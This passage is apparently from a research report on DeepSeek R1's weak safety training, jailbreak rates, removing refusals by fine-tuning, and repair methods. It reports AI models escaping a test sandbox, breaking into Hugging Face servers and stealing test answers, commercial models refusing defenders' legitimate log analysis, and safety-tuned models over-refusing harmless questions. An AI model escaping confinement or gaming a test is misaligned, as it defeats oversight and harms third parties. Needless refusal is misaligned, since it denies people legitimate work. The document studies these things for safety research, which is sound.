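Training R1 to censor political topics did not obviously displace its other safety training, either. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had almost no political censorship in its weights, yet Ying and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to direct requests in Chinese slightly more often than R1 did.

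"Chose" is also a strong word for refusals that regulators required. Regulators required other refusals too, and on those R1 seems to have fallen short of the Chinese government's standard. Ying and colleagues based their questions on that standard, and R1 answered about 22% of them unsafely in Chinese. The later national version of the standard allows 10%. The researchers' questions may be harder than the official ones, so this doesn't prove that R1 would have failed an official test. The most defensible inference is that DeepSeek put more effort into the refusals its regulator was likely to check, and that similar effort could have reduced R1's compliance with direct requests, though perhaps not with jailbreaks.

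### Do Western models do the same?

Western models also have political leanings, some of which favour China's government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in English and in Chinese. An AI judge found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Human raters who compared answers from the older GPT-3.5 found the Chinese answer more favourable 75% of the time, and they saw no difference on questions unrelated to China.

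Waight and colleagues trace this to training data. In a large public collection of Chinese web text, 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers also gave an older Llama model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. R1 presumably picked up some of its slant this way, in addition to whatever DeepSeek trained into it.

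This bias differs from R1's, however. Waight and colleagues measured which of two answers was friendlier, and a friendlier answer can still be accurate and complete, whereas R1 withholds facts that it has learned. Western companies have also intervened more directly. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI admitted a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic, and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, groups Grok with R1 for this reason. Grok's owner is Elon Musk, not a government, but that difference may not reassure a user who gets a slanted answer.

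Promptfoo, CAISI, Pan and Xu, and Naseh and colleagues all compared R1 with Western models on subjects that are sensitive in China and that American companies have little reason to censor. Their results are strong evidence that R1 is far more censored than American models on Chinese politics. They can't establish which models are more biased overall, because that would require equally thorough questions about subjects that are awkward for American companies and their government.

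## Why did R1 comply with harmful requests so readily?

Researchers have offered four explanations for why R1 helped with harmful requests so readily, even though DeepSeek had trained it to avoid questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen. DeepSeek may have given R1 too little safety training, or learning to reason may have weakened its refusals. Its visible chain of thought may have contained harmful detail that its answers left out. DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may also have made R1 more willing to comply. More than one explanation can be true, but the evidence is strongest for too little safety training.

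### Four hundred steps

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model trained only to predict the text of web pages and e-books. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the company then trained it on about 800,000 example answers, three quarters of them in mathematics and programming. Most of the rest were general examples such as writing, translation and role-play. DeepSeek reused some of V3's training data for these general examples, so they may have included refusals, but the paper doesn't list harmful requests as a category.

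DeepSeek made harmlessness an explicit goal only in the last round of reinforcement learning. That round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used its safety reward model, which scores answers as safe or unsafe, only in the final 400. The reinforcement learning data had 12,000 questions on harmlessness, 66,000 on helpfulness and about 80,000 reasoning problems.

R1 probably didn't get through all 12,000. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step in an earlier round and kept most of the same settings, so 400 steps would cover 12,800 questions of all kinds. If those were all general questions, in proportion to the pool, the number on harmlessness was about

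$$12{,}800 \times \frac{12{,}000}{12{,}000 + 66{,}000} \approx 2{,}000$$

The true number could be lower if reasoning problems took up part of these steps, or higher if DeepSeek favoured safety questions. For comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, for 10,400 steps on reasoning alone.

DeepSeek kept R1's safety training brief partly to protect the model's other abilities. It found that longer training with learned reward models could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score higher without doing the job better. In its example, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

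The last round still changed R1 a great deal. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek published results on about 20 benchmarks at each of five stages of development, but none measures refusals, so outsiders can't tell how the round affected safety.

DeepSeek trained R1's distilled versions on example answers, without reinforcement learning, so comparing them with the full model may show what that step taught R1. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the full R1 responded safely to 84.7% of 310 direct harmful requests, compared with 55.3% for the 70-billion-parameter distilled version. On 250 jailbreak prompts, the full R1 did no better, with 62.8% safe responses against the distilled version's 67.2%. Size and other differences may contribute, but these results are roughly what we would expect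 if the last round of reinforcement learning taught R1 to refuse obvious harmful requests and little more.

Marjanović and colleagues called R1's failures unsurprising because the model lacked extensive safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suspected the same cause. Both groups were guessing from R1's behaviour, but DeepSeek's later account of the training largely supports them.

### Learning the rules or only the scores

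OpenAI trained o1 to refuse differently, by teaching it the text of a safety policy and how to reason about it. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published a month before R1's release, describes the method.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It gives the model a prompt and the relevant part of the policy, and the model writes a chain of thought about how the policy applies, followed by an answer. Another model, also given the policy, filters out bad examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that follow the policy.

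DeepSeek also based its safety labels on written guidelines, but the training it describes gave R1 only the resulting scores, so R1 had to infer the rules from how its answers scored. OpenAI argues that a model trained this way needs more data and learns less clearly where the boundaries are.

R1's behaviour fits that argument. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks how to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1 notes in its chain of thought that this may be illegal and that it should consider the ethics, then gives the advice anyway. The researchers concluded that R1 often recognises a risk but hasn't learned what to do about it. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 usually refuses if it considers safety in its chain of thought and decides the request is unacceptable, and otherwise helps.

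OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while also refusing fewer harmless requests. However, OpenAI was testing its own model. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from o1's safety training, because o1 differs from the other three models in many other ways.

Giving R1 a policy to read would probably not have been enough. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tried it, R1 sometimes reasoned its way around the rules by assigning an unsafe request to a more lenient category. Some researchers avoid relying on a weak model by having a stronger one write the training examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) takes this approach and reports that larger teacher models were safer on the training prompts.

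### Did learning to reason weaken R1's refusals?

The most striking evidence that R1 readily complied with harmful requests comes from DeepSeek's own jailbreak test. Without filters, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the prompts, compared with 36.4% for V3, which shares its base model. If reasoning were the only difference between the two models, it would almost certainly explain the gap.

However, DeepSeek trained both R1 and V3 from V3-Base, rather than R1 from V3, and V3-Base had no safety training to lose. DeepSeek trained the two models on different examples and probably gave them different amounts of safety training. R1 also writes a chain of thought, which the judge may have read and marked as unsafe.

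Other comparisons of R1 and V3 are also inconsistent. On AIR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues found 61% of V3's answers unsafe, compared with 48% of R1's. But when they asked the models to misuse a tool for running code, R1 complied half the time and V3 only 18% of the time. Ying and colleagues found R1 less safe than V3 on direct requests, but by a far wider margin in English than in Chinese. Uneven safety training could easily cause this difference between languages, but there would be no obvious reason for it if reasoning alone had weakened R1's refusals.

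A better test is to measure a model that already refuses harmful requests, train it to reason, and measure it again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using three reasoning models that, by their account, other developers had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and measured its reasoning with the GPQA science questions.

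| Model | GPQA score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 60.4% |

Of the three models compared, those that reasoned better gave harmful answers more often. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and one may not belong in the comparison. Huang and colleagues used the "instruct" version of Qwen as the starting point, but DeepSeek lists the base version as the parent of its distilled model. The distilled model may therefore never have had the refusals it appears to have lost. The results for LIMO and s1.1 don't have this problem, and the increase in harmful answers was very large for s1.1.

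The 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 started from a safety-trained Llama. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 350 pairs of answers from the two models, it judged the parent safer in 45.7% and the distilled model safer in 32.3%. The distilled model still easily beat the original Llama base model, which had no safety training, so it had kept some of what its parent learned. Zhou and colleagues also found the distilled model less safe than its parent on all four tests of harmful requests, by 4 to 27 points.

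These experiments show that reasoning training can weaken refusals, but they don't show that the reasoning is the cause. Zhou and colleagues point to earlier work showing that further training on example answers can damage a model's safety. Separating the two effects would require training a second copy of the same model on a similar amount of harmless material without chains of thought, which Huang and colleagues did not do.

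There is also good evidence that a model can reason well and still refuse harmful requests. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested 96 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's V3.1, which can run with or without a chain of thought. The prompts succeeded 25% of the time with it and 34% without it. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that reasoning makes V3.1 less safe. In the same test, the prompts succeeded 40% of the time on R1-0528 and 67% on a V3 model from two months earlier. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It also found that distillation and other later training may systematically reduce safety. The risk seems to come from teaching a model to reason without also teaching it to refuse.

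### Hiding the chain and skipping it

Some of R1's measured failures were only in its chain of thought, so hiding the chain raised its HarmBench safety score from 35.0% to 58.0%, most of the way to V3's 67.0%.

DeepSeek had tried to prevent this by basing its safety reward on R1's whole response, including the chain of thought, but evidently that wasn't enough. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer.

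R1's final answers were also often unsafe, so the chain of thought can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues judged the chain and the final answer separately for R1 and its distilled versions. On direct requests, about 59% of responses contained something unsafe, including 22% that were unsafe only in the chain. Hiding the chain would therefore have left about 37% unsafe. On jailbreak prompts, hiding it would have helped even less, cutting the rate from 51% to 43%.

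Making the models skip the chain of thought had a far larger effect. When Jiang and colleagues forced the six distilled models to answer immediately, all of them responded safely to at least 95% of direct requests and 89% of jailbreak prompts. The smallest model had responded safely to only 19% of direct requests when it could write a chain first. So these models were able to refuse, but something about writing the chain led them to comply.

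In the same experiment, forcing the models to think for longer than usual also made them safer, which complicates the idea that reasoning makes models less likely to refuse. The 70-billion-parameter version went from 55% to 87% on direct requests, perhaps because it had more time to identify the problem. The effect of skipping the chain may also have another explanation. R1's stock political answers came with an empty chain, so models trained on its outputs may have learned to associate an empty chain with refusing. If so, they might also refuse harmless requests, which this part of the study didn't test.

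Skipping the chain of thought also removes the reasoning that people use these models for, so it is more useful as evidence about why R1 complied than as a fix.

### Was cheap training to blame?

Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation made R1 more likely to comply with harmful requests. Cisco's test could not isolate their effect because that would have required a version of R1 trained differently.

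The list is also a poor guide to what made R1 cheap or unsafe. OpenAI used reinforcement learning and chains of thought for o1, which did far better in Cisco's tests. DeepSeek used the distillation that Cisco describes to make smaller models from R1, so it can't have damaged R1 itself. A reader commenting on Cisco's post objected to its suggestion that the methods had "compromised" R1's safety, since DeepSeek might have put little effort into safety.

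Ying and colleagues similarly suggested that DeepSeek may have neglected safety in its low-cost training of V3. This version of the argument is more plausible, because a company can save money by doing less safety work even if its training methods don't themselves harm safety. Whether DeepSeek would have saved much depends on what safety training costs.

### Attempts to repair the models

Within weeks of R1's release, researchers began trying to make its distilled versions safer. Their results show how much training this takes and how else that training affects the models.

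Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, a set of 40,000 examples. They gave harmless and harmful prompts to the 70-billion-parameter distilled model and kept a prompt only if all five responses to it were safe. Every example includes the model's chain of thought. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts paired with short answers from GPT-3.5.

Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short, fixed reasoning chain and a refusal. The other set was a sample of SafeChain.

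For RealSafe-R1, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had the full R1 write the examples. They gave it harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse if it noticed a clear risk, and kept only the refusals. This left 15,000 examples, a third of them jailbreaks. They named STAR-1, by Wang and colleagues, as a parallel effort on the same problem.

The table shows one model from each experiment, before and after training. The RealSafe-R1 safety figures are average compliance scores from 0 to 1, and the other safety figures are shares of unsafe responses. MATH-500 is a set of 500 math problems.

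| Training data | Model | Examples | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | R1 distilled 7B | 40,000 | 64% → 47% | 50% → 39% | 83.4% → 83.6% |
| GPT-3.5 answers | R1 distilled 7B | 40,000 | 64% → 5% | 50% → 3% | 83.4% → 79.4% |
| SafeChain sample | s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 60% → 31% | Not tested | 91.6% → 87.4% |
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 60% → 1% | Not tested | 91.6% → 48.8% |
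| RealSafe-R1 | R1 distilled 32B | 15,000 | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 95.9% → 95.7% |

Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability a "safety tax". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the change as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

where *J*ᵣ is the model's reasoning performance, *θ*₀ is the model before safety training and *θ* is the model after it. If the result is negative, its size is the tax. For s1.1 with DirectRefusal, average accuracy over three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, a tax of about 31 points. That left it worse at reasoning than the ordinary Qwen model it came from.

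How much safety training weakens reasoning depends heavily on the examples. Training on short answers teaches a reasoning model to stop reasoning. The GPT-3.5 answers, for example, barely affected the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Examples with full chains of thought did much less harm, and RealSafe-R1's did especially little, probably because R1 had written them in its own style. The 32-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 lost about three points on AIME 2024, roughly one question out of 30, and nothing on GPQA.

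But RealSafe-R1 had a different drawback, which its title, promising safety "without Compromising Reasoning Capability", doesn't mention. The models became more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested them on 250 such questions. The original 32-billion-parameter model fully answered 94%, and the safety-trained version answered 79%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 90% to under 10%. The researchers describe this as "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", which understates the change in the smaller model. The increase isn't surprising, because all of their training examples were refusals.

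Later methods try to reduce this safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training, and cites a finding that shorter reasoning chains in the safety examples can improve the trade-off. *SAVeR$^2$* first trains a model to reason about safety, then picks examples of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement learning on rewards that software can verify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that such methods shrink the tax but leave "a slight drawback".

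### Do the repairs survive strong attacks?

RealSafe-R1's safety training helps against jailbreaks, but not nearly as much as it does against direct requests. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.00 on direct requests, 0.10 under one kind of jailbreak and 0.27 under a stronger automated attack (lower is safer). The original model scored 0.61 and 0.73 under the same two attacks, so this is a large improvement, but a determined attacker would still get a good deal of help.

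The repair also seems to hold less well in larger models. Under the stronger attack, the repaired 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the 8-billion one and 0.27 for the largest. The full R1 is about 20 times larger than that, and none of these experiments retrained it. Small models may score well simply because they refuse nearly everything.

The 3% jailbreak rate for the model trained on GPT-3.5 answers overstates how well it resists jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues took their training prompts and test jailbreaks from the same collection, so the model had been trained on very similar attacks. Huang and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and some of their harmful questions were mild, such as a request for a Spanish swear word.

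A model can handle direct requests safely and still be vulnerable to attacks. In tests by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 0.04 on direct requests without any repair, but 0.75 under the stronger attack, slightly worse than the unrepaired R1 model of the same size.

### Cost or priorities?

Computing cost can't explain why DeepSeek didn't do more safety training. The DirectRefusal training of the 32-billion-parameter model took ten minutes on eight GPUs, which would cost less than $3 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes in its own accounts. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3-Base into R1, including R1-Zero, at $294,000. Even if the same safety training had cost a thousand times as much for the full R1, it would have added only about 1%.

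The more serious drawback was damage to the product. DirectRefusal would have ruined R1 as a reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1's approach would have made it refuse more harmless questions. DeepSeek was competing on reasoning scores, so it had a reason to avoid both. But it had accepted a lower score on a Chinese factual test when safety training made R1 refuse other questions.

DeepSeek may also not have known how to make R1 safer in time. OpenAI described deliberative alignment only on 20 December 2024, SafeChain came out in February 2025 and RealSafe-R1 in April. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it could not have copied the last two, though it could have delayed the release, or measured R1's refusals and published the results.

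R1's record on direct requests is hard to excuse, because a small team reduced a distilled model's score on them to zero using examples that R1 itself had written. DeepSeek therefore had the material it needed, and most likely gave this work a low priority under time pressure that was largely self-imposed. Jailbreaks were harder to prevent, and still worked on the repaired models and, less often, on o1. More safety training would probably have brought R1's jailbreak score of 85.9% closer to V3's 36.4%, but nothing in these experiments suggests that training alone could have brought it close to zero.

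## What changes when anyone can download the model?

More safety training would have made R1 refuse more often, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training. The same is true of Western open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model, so the choices it makes before release matter more.

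### Filters, refusals and recalls

DeepSeek's risk control system runs on DeepSeek's own servers and doesn't come with the download. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that users can easily switch it off. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), such a filter can still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build on. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

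A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but further training or direct edits to the weights can remove them. Training on a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and people have already made thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because everyone else can download the result. Companies can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it on their own harmless data.

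Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive this kind of tampering. Papers introducing these defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of training examples or more. But *Open Technical Problems* reports that when other teams attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps of hostile training.

A developer also can't recall a model once people have copies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. When DeepSeek released R1-0528, existing copies of the original R1 stayed as they were. DeepSeek also can't see what people do with those copies, so it can't spot a criminal user and close the account.

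### Why prompt tests give a lower bound

Nearly all published safety tests of R1 prompted an unaltered model. In its 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI warns that such results are a "lower bound" on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model. CAISI did not test any versions with the refusals removed.

Someone with the weights can use either a jailbreak or an altered copy, whichever works better. If jailbreaks get answers to a share *p* of harmful requests, and an altered copy answers a share *m*, the share open to that person is

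$$\max(p, m) \ge p$$

A prompt test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests as released, not after further training. This makes little difference for R1-0528, which already complied with 94% of such requests in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test. It makes a large difference for gpt-oss, which probably complied with no more than 32% in that test, because OpenAI's own researchers had already reported that further training could bring its refusal rate close to zero. A skilled attacker could therefore get about the same compliance from either model, and would care more about which is more capable.

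*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that further training can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model. The "uncensored" models it lists include a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

Prompt tests are still useful, because many users will never alter a model, and people who use R1 through a hosting company can't. For these people, R1's weak refusals make harmful answers much easier to get.

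### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

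The version trained to stop refusing performed about as well as before on general benchmarks. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On one set of written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

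OpenAI's hacking version of gpt-oss barely improved on the original. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so OpenAI gained nothing by removing its refusals.

OpenAI rates a model's biology risk as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An internal advisory group concluded that even the altered versions of the gpt-oss models did not reach this threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

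This was OpenAI's judgement of a product it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was limited and the tools they gave the model were simple. So even a test with hostile training doesn't establish an upper limit. But it is much more informative than a refusal test, and *Open Technical Problems* identifies no other known case of a developer reporting a hostile-training test before releasing a frontier open-weight model. DeepSeek published no such test of R1.

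### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The most promising safeguard for an open model is to keep it from learning dangerous information. Further training is then much less effective at making the model dangerous, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material related to biological weapons. In the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the total. A more selective version used a second model to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did no worse on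 unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models largely resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary training on unrelated text quickly undid those added safeguards but didn't weaken the filtered models.

Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend thousands of times as much, so filtering may not stop a well-funded group. The models were also about a hundredth the size of R1, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

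Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. None of the defences they tried withstood hostile training combined with supplied text. But they note that a user who can find the right text could also read it without the model.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some harmful content and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Half a dataset is still plenty to learn from, so the result may reflect how mildly OpenAI filtered more than the limits of filtering in general.

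The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. How to filter for hacking is also less clear, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. However, the Chinese developer Moonshot has since removed cyberattack material from one model's training data.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave Z.ai a chance to fix any serious problems the partners found before anyone could download the weights.

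### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. Naseh and colleagues could show that R1's censorship is in the model because they ran the model themselves. Jiang and colleagues could make the distilled models skip their chains of thought and see how refusals changed. No outsider could do the same with o1, whose weights are private.

Local copies also protect data, because a hospital or bank can run R1 on its own machines without sending records to DeepSeek or an American company. This addresses the privacy concern that led Italy to block DeepSeek's app, but it doesn't fix the model's weak refusals.

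There is also a political argument for publishing weights. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere, and he questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. These are good reasons for some developers to publish weights, but they don't justify doing so without safety tests. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it, and the model offers the same inspection and local control as R1.

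### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, and had reduced their refusals for the test (OpenAI, 2026). The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied their test environment with code packages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

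Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was responsible, describes a log of more than 17,000 events that its staff wanted AI models to analyse. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. According to Forlini, a later report from Hugging Face identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

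OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for the investigation when the two companies made contact. The evidence for the refusals comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so has an interest in showing that they are useful. But it draws a modest conclusion, advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines and saying that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

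GLM-5.2 was useful even though it had safeguards, and CAISI found that it refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models. Such programmes can reduce wrongful refusals, but companies that use them still have to send their data to someone else. The attack also came from closed models whose developer had reduced their safeguards, so keeping the weights private did not prevent it.

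### How much harm does a weakly guarded model add?

A model's marginal risk is the harm it enables beyond what other tools already allow. When R1 came out, people could already download Llama 3.1, which did almost as badly in Cisco's test. R1's compliance with harmful requests therefore added little for someone prepared to use a jailbreak. Its better reasoning probably added more, since Zhou and colleagues found its unsafe answers more helpful than V3's.

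When developers judge each release by its marginal risk, every new open model makes the next one look less dangerous. OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by arguing that another open model already did about as well on most biology tests. The comparison included R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

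Reports of misuse show that criminals and spies use both open and closed models. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro together with Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on governments and financial firms. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports on attacks against Asian organisations. But Lawfare describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

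These cases suggest that many attackers would find help even if DeepSeek's models refused more often. Lawfare judges that open models speed up the work of expert hackers but can't run whole campaigns on their own. The harm from altered open models is clearer with images. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

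TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, makes the strongest claim about DeepSeek. It found that Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). This doesn't show that DeepSeek caused the increase. The groups may have been expanding anyway, and OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* notes that the researchers couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used.

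According to a Thai-language summary by the news agency InfoQuest (2026), TeamT5's chief analyst said that hackers like DeepSeek for its ability, low cost and light restrictions on hacking. They choose it over Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3 partly because DeepSeek's safeguards are looser. These hackers could use Kimi K3 instead if removing its refusals were effortless, but altering and running a model that large takes expertise and a lot of hardware. Built-in refusals may therefore put off even some skilled attackers.

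## Have later Chinese models closed the gap?

Hackers may prefer DeepSeek's models to Kimi K3 because of looser safeguards, and tests from late 2025 to December 2026 show that safeguards do vary among Chinese models. The newer models refuse most plainly harmful requests, many of which R1 would have answered. Their resistance to jailbreaks ranges from almost none in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in May 2026, to fairly good in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in July 2026.

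### DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026. Within weeks FAR.AI, an American research group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, tested it through DeepSeek's own developer interface. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

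R1 did much worse, giving harmful answers to 46% of the plain requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs that Marjanović and colleagues tested. The fall from 46% to zero probably reflects a real change in the model, although the two teams used different questions, and requests about weapons of mass destruction are among the easiest to recognise as dangerous.

Jailbreaks still worked almost every time. Struppek and colleagues tried three, none of which required machine learning expertise, and each succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject. They estimated that the easiest would take an attacker about 15 minutes and the hardest two and a half hours. The easiest was also the most successful. Someone had posted it on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro, the new flagship.

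After these jailbreaks, V4-Pro gave detailed answers and kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and programming. Some other jailbreaks get a model to comply but leave its answers too muddled to be of much use.

These results show no progress since R1-0528, which complied 94% of the time in the jailbreak test that NIST published. The attacks differed, though, so the results don't show that V4-Pro was worse.

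DeepSeek's filter had stopped most jailbreaks in the company's own test of R1. FAR.AI's attacks went through DeepSeek's servers and still succeeded, so either the company did not apply the same filter to its developer interface or the filter missed the attacks.

DeepSeek looks better on a Chinese benchmark from a few months earlier. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, with and without five jailbreak methods. Anthropic's Claude models ranked safest, with the DeepSeek and GPT models alongside them or close behind. That ranking combines weapons and crime with subjects such as robotics and environmental harm, so a model can place well overall and still fail when someone tries to get past its refusals on the most dangerous subjects.

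Tong and colleagues also found that V3.2-Speciale, which DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2 on several measures. They concluded that extending a model's reasoning tends to make it less safe. But the two versions were trained differently, as were R1 and V3 in the earlier comparisons, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

### DeepSeek's August update and its newest model

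DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August and paid Concordia AI to evaluate the new version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The evaluators compared the update with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the tests with and without guardrails (protections added around the model).

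Concordia AI found that the August version was substantially safer than the April one. With guardrails on, it did as well as or better than the comparable open-weight models, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

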